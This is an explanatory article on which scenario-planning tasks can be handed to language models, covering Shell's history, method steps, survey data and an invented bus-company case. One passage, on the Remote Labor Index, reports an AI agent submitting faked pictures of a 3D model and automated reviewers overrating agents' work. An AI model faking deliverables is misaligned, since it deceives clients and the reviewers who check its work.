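# Dividing the work between people and AI in scenario planning

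## What scenario planning is and what steps it involves

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can predict. Planners build a small set of different scenarios, rather than a single forecast, and use them to test and choose strategies. Each scenario describes one possible future, which need not be the most likely, and how it could come about. The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military began using the method in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford et al., 2026). The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Ministries, city planners and companies now use it, mostly to plan ten or twenty years ahead.

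For most of that time people did the work themselves, through interviews, desk research and long meetings. AI models can now do parts of it, and planners have to decide which parts to hand over. Management research offers them little help so far. In their introduction to a journal's special issue on scenario planning, Chermack and colleagues mention that several of the papers submitted on AI did not pass review. The four published articles are about other topics.

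### Scenarios and forecasts

Scenario planners describe several possible futures by varying their view of how a system works. Forecasters, by contrast, usually extend past trends to say what to expect, and they may vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get a high, a middle and a low figure. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), points out that all three figures still come from one fixed view of the system, so they become less reliable the further ahead one looks. *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008) draws the possible futures as a funnel that widens with distance from the present. Each scenario is one path through the funnel.

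Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, made the best-known case against relying on forecasts. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that forecasts are often right because the world often stays much as it was. He thought this made them dangerous, since managers come to trust them and they then fail at the large turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

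Some of the future, however, is predictable. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people can predict that high water will reach the towns downstream, and roughly on which day. Planners can keep these elements the same in every scenario and vary the rest.

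### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

From 1965 Shell planned six years ahead using a computerised system called the Unified Planning Machinery, on the assumption that the world would offer "more of the same". Studies that looked further ahead suggested that demand for oil would outgrow what the producing countries would want to supply. In September 1972 Wack's team showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies ran short around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The three scenarios in this family differed in whether private firms, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage.

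The team built the B family of scenarios, in which there was enough oil, largely to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers happy to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war, accident or surge in demand that would call for spare capacity.

The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, two years earlier than in the scenarios. Wack believed that the work had prepared Shell's managers for it, but he reported that in the months after the 1972 presentation no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on it. The prices in the scenarios were also too low. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, notes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price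 in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, while his own guess had been $10 to $12. He also traces an expensive mistake to the early scenarios, Shell's 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business, but still counts the ability to think in alternative futures as a huge advantage to the company.

Accounts differ on how much the scenarios contributed to Shell's success. Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly at Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found "no solid examples" of the company anticipating developments better than its rivals (*Living in the Futures*, 2013). *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that the historian Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Turnbull concludes from Wack's papers that they did influence the company, but adds that other companies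 were also warning governments of shortages. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) presents the scenarios largely as instruments of persuasion, with which Shell tried to shape what governments and the public expected of oil companies. The record supports the narrower claim that Shell's directors had considered something like the crisis before it arrived. Whether the company did better as a result is much harder to establish, because we can't observe how it would have done without scenarios.

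### The steps

Procedures vary a good deal, but Kosow and Gaßner find wide agreement on the general course, which they divide into five phases. A finer division gives eight steps. An invented example is a city transport authority considering whether to build a tram line.

1. Define the object of investigation, which is what the scenarios are about: the decision, organisation, region and time horizon they serve. Here it is the tram decision, in this city, with a view to 2045. The boundary matters. In GO-Science's example, a team that studies only the future of the car is likely to miss wider shifts in how people get about.
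2. Find and select the key factors, the influences on the object of investigation from which planners will build the scenarios. (Some authors call them drivers or descriptors.) The authority might choose ridership, home working, public funding and the price of electricity. Planners collect candidates from desk research, interviews or workshops and often rank them by importance and uncertainty.
3. Develop projections. A projection is one possible future state of a key factor, such as "ridership is high in 2045". Each factor gets at least two.
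4. Judge which projections fit together. High ridership sits badly with a city in which most people work from home. Planners may settle such matters by discussion, or they may give each pair of projections a cross-impact score, a number usually from -3 to +3 for how strongly one hinders or favours the other.
5. Form the scenarios by choosing a few combinations of projections. A consistent scenario is a combination whose projections do not contradict one another under the scores given.
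6. Elaborate them. A bare combination becomes a story, an image or some other vivid account, perhaps a day in the life of a commuter in 2045.
7. Interpret them, which means working out what each scenario would mean for this particular organisation and its choices.
8. Choose a response. The authority can test each option (build now, build in stages, buy buses) against every scenario, keep what holds up in most of them and change what does not.

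In practice, the steps are less orderly than this. Wack found it almost impossible to arrive at useful scenarios directly, because his team first needed a rough exploratory set to learn which questions to ask. Organisations also tend to stop early. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and co-authors of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published under reporting rules. Many of the companies treated the exercise as form-filling, and only some could point to a changed investment or business model. They had produced scenarios but had done little of steps 7 and 8.

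### A fixed frame or a systematic combination

Planners use two main procedures to turn key factors into scenarios. In the more common one, a workshop, they fix a frame in advance, often two uncertainties that give four scenarios. As GO-Science describes it, a group of at least eight to twelve people starts with ten or more factors that are both important and uncertain, and turns each into a line between two opposite outcomes. They sort the lines into two groups that are independent of each other, choose or create one axis from each group, and cross the two axes. Everyone then helps to describe life in each of the four quadrants, and the group names each quadrant. The workshop takes at least four or five hours, plus time to write up the results.

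Wack had tried something similar at Shell's French company around 1970. He crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the French rules on oil (unchanged or liberalised) and was disappointed, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, such grids were never central to Shell's practice. People associate the grid with Shell because Peter Schwartz, who ran its scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted the grid at a consultancy.

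The other procedure keeps many factors in play and combines their projections systematically. Ten factors with three projections each allow 59,049 combinations, and a full set of cross-impact scores for them has 810 entries. Software can discard the inconsistent combinations, but people or further rules must then pick a handful of the rest. Kosow and Gaßner put the useful maximum at four or five scenarios. Shell began with six or seven and later used three, but having three tempted managers to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 it normally used two.

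A grid is quick to make, and everybody in the room can see where the scenarios came from. But it has only two axes, so other factors enter only if the participants happen to think of them. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, gives an example that covers war or peace between each of 15 pairs of countries. That makes 32,768 possible outcomes, where a grid has four. The paper also describes a drawback of the usual systematic methods, which produce an end state without the chain of events that leads to it, so somebody still has to supply the story.

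The procedure affects how much a computer can do. With a grid, people use most of their judgement to choose the two axes and imagine the quadrants. In systematic combination, they mostly use it to assign hundreds of small scores, and ordinary software has long been able to calculate the rest.

### What makes a good set

Abdelwahed and colleagues use five quality criteria that recur in the literature, though some lists also include transparency or creativity. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen, whether or not it is likely. It should be internally consistent and relevant, offering some insight into the decision at hand. It should also challenge what the organisation conventionally expects. Finally, the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

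A careful reader can check from the text alone whether each scenario is consistent and whether the scenarios differ meaningfully from one another. Even someone who knows nothing about the transport authority can notice that a scenario has empty offices and packed commuter trams in the same year, or that four scenarios differ only in their growth rates.

Plausibility is harder to judge because readers need knowledge of the world as well as the text, and audiences disagree about what is plausible. Chermack and colleagues describe a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center that wrote scenarios giving commercial space companies a larger role. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, many believing that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. SpaceX, a private company, has carried NASA's astronauts into orbit since 2020.

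Whether a scenario is relevant and challenging depends on its audience, because the same scenario may unsettle one board and tell another nothing new. Scenarios can also pass some tests and fail others. By Wack's account, Shell's 1971 scenarios covered a wide range of futures and each was internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. In the 1980s managers again largely ignored the team's work, so in 1988 its new head, Kees van der Heijden, had planners interview executives at length about their concerns. His successor held more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. Even when planners know these concerns, relevance and challenge conflict, as Wilkinson and Kupers observe, because a relevant scenario can be too familiar and executives may ignore a challenging one.

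Planners can reduce the dependence on the audience by writing down what the organisation worries about and what future it expects. Abdelwahed and colleagues include both in the input to their program, which can then check scenarios against them automatically. The check can be no better than the written statement, so someone who knows the organisation well has to write it.

### Language models, tacit knowledge and human oversight

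A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that can read, write and reason in language. Planners can ask one to suggest key factors, draft projections, fill in cross-impact scores or write the finished story, so automation is no longer limited to the calculation in steps 4 and 5.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down and may be unable to put into words. For example, a depot manager may sense that a new timetable will fail before being able to say why. Foresight researchers have often argued that several steps in scenario planning need such knowledge and therefore need people. Tacit knowledge can also mislead. Chermack and colleagues, summarising an article by Sadler-Smith and Metz, note that intuition built through long experience can reinforce business-as-usual thinking.

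People can oversee a machine's share of the work in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must act on or approve the machine's output before work continues. For example, the transport authority's planner might have to accept each key factor before the LLM drafts any projections. With a human over the loop, the LLM would do everything from the key factors to the finished stories while the planner supervised and stepped in only when something looked wrong.

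## Why some tasks were said to need people, and whether the reasons hold

Foresight researchers have commonly divided scenario planning between machines, which analyse data, and people, who define what is being studied, develop projections, and interpret and elaborate the scenarios. The best-documented support for this division is a 2023 literature review by Ködding, Koldewey and Dumitrescu. The review is a sound account of the tools that existed at the time, but a list of existing tools is weak evidence about what machines cannot do. Researchers also have several reasons for keeping a task with people, and better machines directly weaken only one of them.

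### The tools that researchers had built

Ködding and co-authors noted that companies were using scenarios less, even though they remained satisfied with the results. The authors therefore attributed the decline to the method's complexity and the time it takes, and searched the research literature for digital technologies that could help. They searched two databases for English-language papers of any date, combining ten terms for scenario methods with 18 for digital technologies and AI, and got 1,802 hits. They narrowed these to 208 by title, 103 by abstract and 18 by full text, then added eight publications they had found by hand, for a total of 26.

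The 26 publications mentioned 38 uses of technology. Ködding and co-authors merged these into 14 distinct uses, because some authors had described the same approach in successive papers and others had pursued the same goal by different means. Planners could put the 14 uses into practice with 23 technologies. Five of the uses helped to find key factors. Typically, a text-mining program sorted a large body of documents into topics, and people then discussed the suggestions, added their own and made the selection. Two more uses reduced the work of judging which projections fit together. In an example from 2009, software filled in part of the table of judgements by following rules that people had written. Another use generated scenarios with planning software. In the two uses that concerned elaboration, the software only supplied material, for instance by picking out useful documents, and people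 did the creative part.

The authors then sorted the uses by how far the machine's help went: collecting data, analysing data, generating knowledge from data or supporting a decision. Most involved analysis. Only one, described in a 2003 paper, supported a decision. It used an artificial neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to recommend key factors. The authors also ranked the technologies by how easily a user can understand where a result came from. Eight of the 23 were fixed algorithms, the easiest kind to explain, such as programs that collect web pages. Others applied hand-written rules or simple machine learning. None used deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that LLMs depend on.

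Ködding and co-authors concluded that technology could make planners more capable but could not replace them. People still defined the object of investigation, developed the projections and interpreted the scenarios, because these tasks "require creativity, tacit knowledge, or qualitative data". They qualified this with the word "currently", which people could easily omit when repeating the conclusion a few years later.

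### Not yet automated, or impossible to automate

The inventory includes a tool only if somebody thought the task worth automating, built the tool and published it in English. A task may therefore have no tool in the inventory because machines cannot do it, but also because nobody tried to automate it, somebody tried and failed but published nothing, or a company sold a tool without describing it in a journal. The authors mention one commercial product, from the firm 4strat, which supports scenario building and partly automates trend monitoring.

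The date of the search matters even more, because LLMs were not yet used in the field. The technologies it found could sort documents, apply rules and search through combinations, but none was designed to draft a page of readable prose. Unsurprisingly, people did all the writing, which is little evidence that writing a scenario needs a person.

Ködding and co-authors also could not get the reasons for the division from a count of tools, so they cited three earlier works, two of them by van Belkom and Steinmüller. They had also consulted van Belkom's framework when choosing their search terms, so the review is not fully independent of the opinion it appears to confirm.

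Van Belkom (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Activities of a Futurist*, thought that futurists were hardly using AI's ability to classify large amounts of data and spot patterns that researchers overlook. The main difficulty, in van Belkom's view, was that AI depends on data and there are none about the future, only about the past. But people have no data about the future either, and they too reason from the past, through memory, training and reading. The argument therefore holds only if people can depart from the past in useful ways and machines cannot.

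Some evidence counts against that step, at least for short-range questions. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, a position paper on AI in policymaking, cites studies in which LLMs that had learned from past human forecasts were nearly as accurate as human forecasters. The paper also reports that groups of LLMs had sometimes matched "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. But scenario planning is different from forecasting. Its most valuable projections often have few precedents, and for those van Belkom's worry remains reasonable.

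Steinmüller's essay *Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?* ("Can AI do futures research?", 2022) grew out of a talk from March 2021. In an English summary, *The Electronic Pythia*, Steinmüller describes AI's role at the time as limited to some kinds of scanning and data analysis, and sets out three possibilities for the long run. AI might go on doing specific tasks, work in teams with researchers as a powerful assistant, or become an oracle whose reasoning people cannot follow. He doubted that it would become an oracle, because he thought a machine without a body and a place in the world has no access to common sense, though he called the question open at best. He also expected clients to demand heavy use of AI because of what they believed it could do, whether or not it could. If he was right, organisations may hand over tasks for reasons that have little to do with the quality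 of the work.

Of the three reasons Ködding and co-authors gave, the need to work with qualitative data has held up least well. Earlier software generally needed numbers, or text that somebody had reduced to word counts, whereas an LLM can work directly with interview notes and policy papers. The argument from creativity depends on how good the output is, which can be tested by comparing people's work with the machine's. Tacit knowledge is a question of what information the machine has, and a more capable machine does not automatically have more of it. People may also want to keep a task because it involves values or responsibility, or because they gain something from doing it, and these reasons would remain even if the machine's work were excellent.

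### Machines do the task worse

Some planners keep a task because they think machines do it worse, a claim that a comparison could refute. A fair comparison would give a current model and experienced planners the same brief and background papers, then ask the people who would use the scenarios to judge the results without knowing who produced them. If the model's work held up in several organisations, planners would no longer have this reason to keep that task. If it fell short, the result would apply only to that model with those instructions, and the comparison would need repeating when a better model came out. A positive result would generally still hold for later models.

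The Remote Labor Index illustrates how quickly negative results can go out of date. It measures how often an AI agent (a program that carries out a long task with little supervision) completes a real freelance project to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes the index and a later round of testing by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind it. The 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers compare each piece of work with a professional's version. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%.

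Many of the projects in the index are creative work, and the pace of improvement is a reason to distrust any claim about machines' limits that rests on tests from 2023 or 2024. However, the index does not measure skill at scenario planning, and even the best agent in the July tests failed on most of the projects.

Part of the improvement came from a second agent, which the testers added to play a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it found nothing more to correct or the budget ran out. Planners could use a similar arrangement to draft scenarios, so machine work can improve even without a new model. The July tests also showed that, outside fields such as programming, the time a person needs for a project is a poor guide to whether an agent can complete it. A transport authority therefore cannot assume that machines will take over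 its quick steps before its slow ones.

The testers also tried to replace the human reviewers with AI models, and failed. The automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one case an agent had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. The same weakness could affect research on scenarios, so a study in which one LLM grades another's scenarios deserves less trust than one in which people who know the subject grade them.

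Whether AI doing a task worse is a good enough reason to leave it to people also depends on the alternative. Ködding and co-authors found that some companies gave up on scenarios because the work took too long. For a small firm that would otherwise have no scenarios, the relevant comparison is between AI-written scenarios and none, rather than with the work of an experienced team. The AI's scenarios could still be worse than none if they were smooth but shallow and gave the firm false confidence.

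### The knowledge is unwritten or confidential

A machine may also lack information that people in the organisation have, as a clever outside consultant would. This is different from lacking ability. The information may be confidential, or nobody may have written it down. Planners often mention these two cases together, but they need different remedies.

Confidential knowledge already exists in documents, but the transport authority may be unable to send some of them, such as a draft budget, to an outside company's servers. It can remove this obstacle by changing its rules, signing a suitable contract or running a model on its own computers. To test whether lack of access was the obstacle, it could give the model the documents under secure conditions and ask insiders to compare its results with and without them. If the insiders still preferred their own version for other reasons, confidentiality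 would not have been the real problem.

Somebody first has to draw out unwritten knowledge, which at Shell took more than 100 long interviews. An organisation could give a model the transcripts of such interviews, and perhaps use the model to conduct some of them. A simulated expert panel (an LLM instructed to argue and decide as several experts would) can't replace these interviews, because the LLM has no access to what, for example, a real depot manager has noticed about their own depot.

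A stronger version of the argument, close to Steinmüller's remark about bodies, is that some knowledge cannot be put into words at all. An organisation can test this too, though less neatly. If it interviewed its people carefully and gave the model everything they said, and insiders still corrected the model's work in ways that later events bore out, that would suggest they know something the interviews missed. If the corrections made no difference to the strategy, or made it worse, the claim would be weaker. Tacit knowledge can mislead, so an insider who disagrees with the model may be wrong.

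The easiest way to test whether a task needs insiders' knowledge is to have a model do it with and without the interview material. If people who know the organisation cannot tell the two results apart, the task did not need that knowledge. This may well happen with projections of electricity prices, but it seems much less likely with a judgement about which departments would resist a tram line.

### The task sets values or carries responsibility

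Some tasks involve deciding what matters or require someone to answer for the result. Pérez-Ortiz makes this argument about government work, and her principles for responsible foresight include fairness between present and future generations, the involvement of marginalised groups and governments' accountability for the future they help to shape. She concludes that AI should complement policymakers' judgement rather than replace it. Her argument is about how governments ought to work, so improvements in AI models would not refute it.

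Scenario planners make such choices earlier than it may seem. If the transport authority limits its study to the city, it has decided that commuters from the villages outside count for less. If its list of key factors leaves out access for disabled passengers, no scenario is likely to show how a tram line would affect them. Both decisions can look technical, and a machine could make either without anyone noticing that it was a choice.

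Publishing a scenario can also change what happens, so somebody has to decide whether to take that risk. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a prediction may influence decision-makers, markets or public opinion in ways that make it come true. She is writing about forecasts, but a city that published a vivid scenario of collapsing bus ridership might discourage operators from buying new buses.

This reason applies to only part of the work, however. Ministers are responsible for papers that their officials draft, and the transport authority's board could likewise take responsibility for a boundary that an LLM had proposed. The board needs a person who understands the proposal well enough to reject it, and preferably several proposals to choose from. A board that approves whatever it receives is responsible in name only, but this can happen with human drafts too.

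Some tasks were said to need people because they involve choices about values, and someone must answer for those choices. Evidence that AI does the work better would not overturn this reason. The reason would not apply if an organisation showed that a particular task contains no choice about values, as when software lists the combinations of projections that are consistent under scores people have already approved. A change in law or accepted practice could also alter who must answer for an automated decision. Otherwise the case for a human decision remains, however good the machine's advice becomes.

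### People benefit from doing it

People may learn from building scenarios, or become more willing to act on them. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, a paper on scenario work with stakeholders, cites earlier research to argue that a sense of ownership matters both for spreading scenarios through an organisation and for using them in planning. On this view, an organisation may lose these benefits if AI produces the finished scenarios for its people.

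Shell's experience fits this view but does not prove it. Its managers had not built the 1972 scenarios, and most of its decision centres were slow to act on them. But there was no comparable group of managers who had built their own scenarios, and Shell's managers may have had other reasons for the delay.

A proper test would have some teams build their own scenarios and give similar teams finished ones of the same quality. Months later, researchers would compare what the teams remembered, whether they recognised early signs of a scenario and whether they had changed any plans. If both groups did equally well, this reason for doing the work by hand would no longer hold. Workshop studies address parts of the question, but participants who enjoy the day or feel involved do not necessarily make better decisions.

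Unlike an argument about quality, this argument can justify keeping a task that machines do better, much as a teacher may still set an essay that a machine could write. But the benefit has to reach the people who will make the decision, and it has to be worth their time. A board member may gain a good deal from arguing about what a scenario means for the tram line and very little from filling in 810 cross-impact scores. Analysts, however, may learn the subject through routine work, and an authority that automates all of it may later have no staff who can judge the machine's output.

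### Which reasons apply to which tasks

The reasons apply more strongly to some of the four tasks that researchers have usually reserved for people than to others. When planners define the object of investigation, they draw on what the organisation knows about its own situation and commit it to a view of whose interests count. A better model could suggest sharper questions, but someone inside the organisation would still have to supply the facts and decide whose interests count.

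Developing projections depends more on broad knowledge of the world, which LLMs have a lot of. The case for giving this task to people therefore rests largely on the quality of their work, and is the most likely to weaken as models improve. The same is true of much of elaboration, except where participants gain something by telling the story themselves. Interpretation concerns a particular organisation and leads directly to decisions, so unwritten knowledge, responsibility and the benefits of taking part are all reasons to give it to people. These expectations are based on the nature of each task, and experiments may not confirm them.

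### How practitioners were using AI in 2025

By mid-2025 many practitioners had stopped observing the old division. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports on a survey, conducted with the OECD, of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. About two-thirds of them used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% applied it to analysing or grouping trends, 63% to scenario development and 60% to horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change.

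The 63% is notable because Ködding and co-authors had found people doing most of that work two years earlier. It comes to roughly 70 people, or about two in five of those surveyed. However, "scenario development" is a loose label that could cover anything from asking for a full set of scenarios to asking for help wording a paragraph. The Forum lists the products people used, with Microsoft's Copilot the most common at 22%, but not the model versions behind them. Newer models have since replaced those of mid-2025, so respondents' doubts about quality are partly about older systems.

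The respondents came from three professional networks, run by the OECD, the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation. Members of such networks probably hear about new tools sooner than a planner in a medium-sized city does. The respondents were also giving opinions about their own profession, and nobody compared the scenarios they made with AI to those they made without it. The survey is therefore good evidence that members of these networks were using AI to develop scenarios, but poor evidence of how well it worked.

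The Forum concludes that experience with AI raises people's opinion of it, but its data don't establish this. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who had not. Experience may have that effect, but people who expected AI to be useful were probably more likely to try it, and some who found it useless may have stopped using it.

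The benefit of AI that users reported most often was saving time (39%), followed by processing data (17%) and generating ideas (12%). Only 7% mentioned better or broader work. The most common doubt, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Many people therefore used AI for scenario development even though distrust of its output was widespread in their profession. This makes sense if a quick draft is worth having even when somebody must correct it, and it means that doubts about quality alone do not stop people from giving a task to AI.

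Other answers match the reasons that do not depend on quality. Some respondents, especially in the public sector, could not give internal documents to AI because of security and confidentiality rules. Only 27% of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for AI in foresight, so in most cases no formal rule settled who was responsible for the results. The Forum warns of "deskilling", in which practitioners rely on the tools and lose the abilities they need to spot what the tools miss. Respondents also repeated van Belkom's objection from five years earlier that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles with unlikely events and disruptions.

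The Forum distinguishes three levels of use. Most practitioners were at the simplest, where AI gathers and summarises material at the research stage and speeds up the work by about 10 to 15%. At the next level, AI serves as a sparring partner that suggests scenarios from material the planner has uploaded, offers ideas for structuring a study and tests people's drafts for weaknesses. Respondents at this level said they could produce more scenarios and try out strategies against more of them. This use is close to the human-AI teams that Steinmüller had described as a long-run possibility in an essay published only three years earlier.

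At the most advanced level, which the Forum calls very rare, practitioners use AI throughout the process, with tools they have adapted or built for it. They automate signal detection, scenario development and strategy testing, and some also use AI to scope the research question. Scoping the question is close to defining the object of investigation, the first of the tasks that Ködding and co-authors had found were done by people.

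## Defining the question the scenarios should answer

To define the question, planners must decide whose decision the scenarios serve, which choices are open, what is in scope, how far ahead to look and what would count as a useful surprise. An LLM can help with each, mainly by asking questions and suggesting alternatives, but insiders still have to supply what only they know.

### What planners have to settle

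Planners start with the people who will use the scenarios. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) describe the University of Oxford's approach, which in their experience works best when it is clear who should learn from the scenarios and what they should learn. Their rule of thumb is to spend twice as much time setting expectations and defining the purpose as producing the scenarios. If that is roughly right, AI that only speeds up production affects about a third of the time spent on these tasks.

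The users also need a choice they can still make. A board that has already signed the contract for a building cannot use scenarios to decide whether to build it.

The Oxford approach draws the boundary by separating two layers. The inner layer contains the customers, suppliers, competitors and others an organisation deals with directly. The outer layer contains what the organisation cannot influence, such as demographic change and energy prices. Each scenario describes changes in the outer layer and how they would alter the inner one. The scenarios leave out the organisation's own decision because their purpose is to test it.

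The horizon should reach beyond what the organisation has already planned. Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, built scenarios for 2040 because that year lay beyond both its 20-year technology outlook and the planned launch of any product it was considering.

A surprise is useful if it upsets an assumption that the organisation's plans depend on. Lang and Ramírez (2024), in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, call an organisation's unexamined assumptions of this kind its "ghost scenario". The insurer AXA, for example, wanted to remain a leader on climate. Its executives explored how the environmental and social standards used to judge companies could change, rather than assuming they would stay the same. In one scenario, technology platforms had taken over the insurers and imposed their own priorities. AXA has since begun preparing strategies for a future in which doing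 well by current standards no longer matters.

Planners can revise the purpose as they learn, according to a guide for boards from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The purpose is also the standard for judging whether the finished scenarios helped the board.

### An invented example: a bus company and its new depot

An invented regional bus company must decide in 2026 whether to buy 60 electric buses and build a depot that should last until 2045. It serves a town, the surrounding villages and a commuter route to a nearby city. The board can approve the whole plan, build the depot in stages and start with 20 buses, or refurbish the old depot and run its diesel buses for longer. The company's ghost scenario is that passenger numbers will grow slowly, the regional government will keep paying for the village routes, and there will be enough drivers.

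An outsider who read the company's ordinary papers would miss three facts:

- The company is holding confidential merger talks with a neighbouring operator, which has a half-empty depot.
- The operations and finance directors disagree about keeping the village routes, and both avoid the subject in meetings.
- The full plan relies on selling the old depot in 2028, but the chair has privately promised the mayor to keep it open until 2030.

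The planners could ask about "the future of mobility", or ask what might happen by 2045 to make the board regret its choice.

| | "The future of mobility" | A usable framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decision | Nobody's in particular | The company's board, in 2026 |
| Open choices | None named | The whole plan, building in stages, or refurbishing the old depot |
| Boundary | All travel, everywhere | Travel in the area the company serves, and the outside conditions that could change it |
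| Horizon | Not stated | 2045, the end of the depot's planned life |
| Useful surprise | Anything new | A plausible future in which the board would regret the option it now prefers |

The first framing could produce an interesting report on self-driving taxis and electric scooters that did not help the board choose. But a broad question can suit a broad group of users. Ramírez and colleagues also describe the Royal Society of Chemistry, which asked how the chemical sciences might change over 10 to 20 years. That was a reasonable question for a body that serves a whole profession, and the society tested each part of its new strategy against the results.

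### How a wrong boundary spoils the later steps

If the bus company's planners study only passengers, fares and competitors, and leave out the electricity supply, nobody will list the grid connection as a key factor, write a projection in which it arrives five years late, or give it a cross-impact score. Software can then rate every scenario as consistent, although all of them depend on enough power being available. The stories may be vivid, and the new depot may do well in each one. The board would then approve the plan with more confidence than before, and could end up with 60 buses it cannot charge.

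Later checks are unlikely to catch this mistake, because they cover only what is in the scenarios. Planning software has the same limitation, since it works from the facts and possible actions people give it. Someone therefore has to go back and look for what is missing.

Britain's railways show how damaging an unexamined assumption can be when assets last for decades. In July 2022 the air temperature passed 40°C for the first time on record and the rails reached about 62°C. Some bent, and operators cancelled many trains and slowed others. Lang and Ramírez trace the disruption to an implicit assumption in the network's design that past climate trends would continue.

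If the boundary is too wide, planners spend time on factors that are irrelevant to the choice, and every extra factor multiplies the combinations they have to consider. LLMs make this mistake easier because they can produce pages of plausible material on almost any subject in minutes.

### The accelerated Oxford process

Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, describe a shorter version of the Oxford approach for managers who cannot wait six months for results. Planners first identify the intended users and uses, in consultation with top management. They then extract the ghost scenario from company documents and conversations, and choose three to five of its assumptions to challenge, again checking with top management. They bring in generative AI only after these steps. It helps them research how those assumptions could fail and develop the scenarios,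 and it helps the intended users apply them. People check the research and the scenarios in workshops.

The Finnish food company Fazer began with questions such as what would happen if its sales volume fell by a tenth or more. These were too focused on the company, so the team turned to outside conditions such as the supply of raw materials. It interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that they agreed the business held. In late March 2024, 20 senior staff worked on eight of these in a two-day workshop, although the planners and management chose only three or four to focus on. A month later, and within two months of starting, the team had about six scenarios, and it then dropped a few. In one scenario, climate change badly damaged the crops that Fazer depends on. The team had previously seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

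Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, began its scenario planning in January 2025 and wanted scenarios by mid-March, in time to prepare a strategy for its board in May. Its strategy team collected assumptions from existing documents, an executive survey and interviews with executives, then grouped them into 15 topics. The team used LLMs to find sources on each topic, then read the sources itself. In February, staff from across the company and several outsiders, including an executive who had recently worked for a close competitor, spent a day mapping chains of events up to 2040. The resulting scenarios tested two assumptions, one about AI's effect on the demand for workers and one about government intervention. An LLM turned the outlines into stories, which the team also made into three-minute videos. Executives discussed the results in March.

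Ramírez and colleagues estimate that generative AI cut the time needed for the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. The estimates do not cover the rest of the process, and the article reports no comparable project without AI. Two of its four authors work for the companies. Part of the saving is on videos, which the companies would not have made without AI. The article does not name the models, but they date from 2025 at the latest, and current ones would probably save more. Much of the speed may have come from concentrating on a few assumptions, which requires no AI.

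The article recommends "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that people lead the reasoning and call on an LLM where it helps. In both companies, people chose the users and the assumptions. Neither company is reported to have used an LLM to make these choices, so the cases do not show that an LLM would have chosen badly.

### What an LLM can add

People often define problems poorly. In *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, Sabbah and Li (2025) draw on earlier research to argue that people consider too few alternatives, impose unnecessary limits on themselves and hurry towards solutions. An LLM could help by proposing other ways to see the problem. Sabbah and Li offer a framework with two illustrations but do not test whether it leads to better questions.

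For the bus company, an LLM might suggest asking how villagers could reach the town if ordinary buses became too expensive, or whether the company needs to own a depot at all. It might also list people the planners had forgotten, such as hospital staff on night shifts or the operator of the local grid. Lang and Ramírez warn that stakeholder maps usually assume a single future, so the planners should ask who would matter in several different futures. Making these suggestions takes mostly general knowledge, and the planners can quickly discard any that do not fit.

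An LLM can also interview managers, or draft questions for a human interviewer. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested a related skill. They wrote 30 business decisions, each containing three of four kinds of ambiguity, such as a vague goal or a conflict between instructions. Four models had to name the three kinds and write a question to resolve each. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% of the kinds right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because picking three of the four kinds at random would average 75%.

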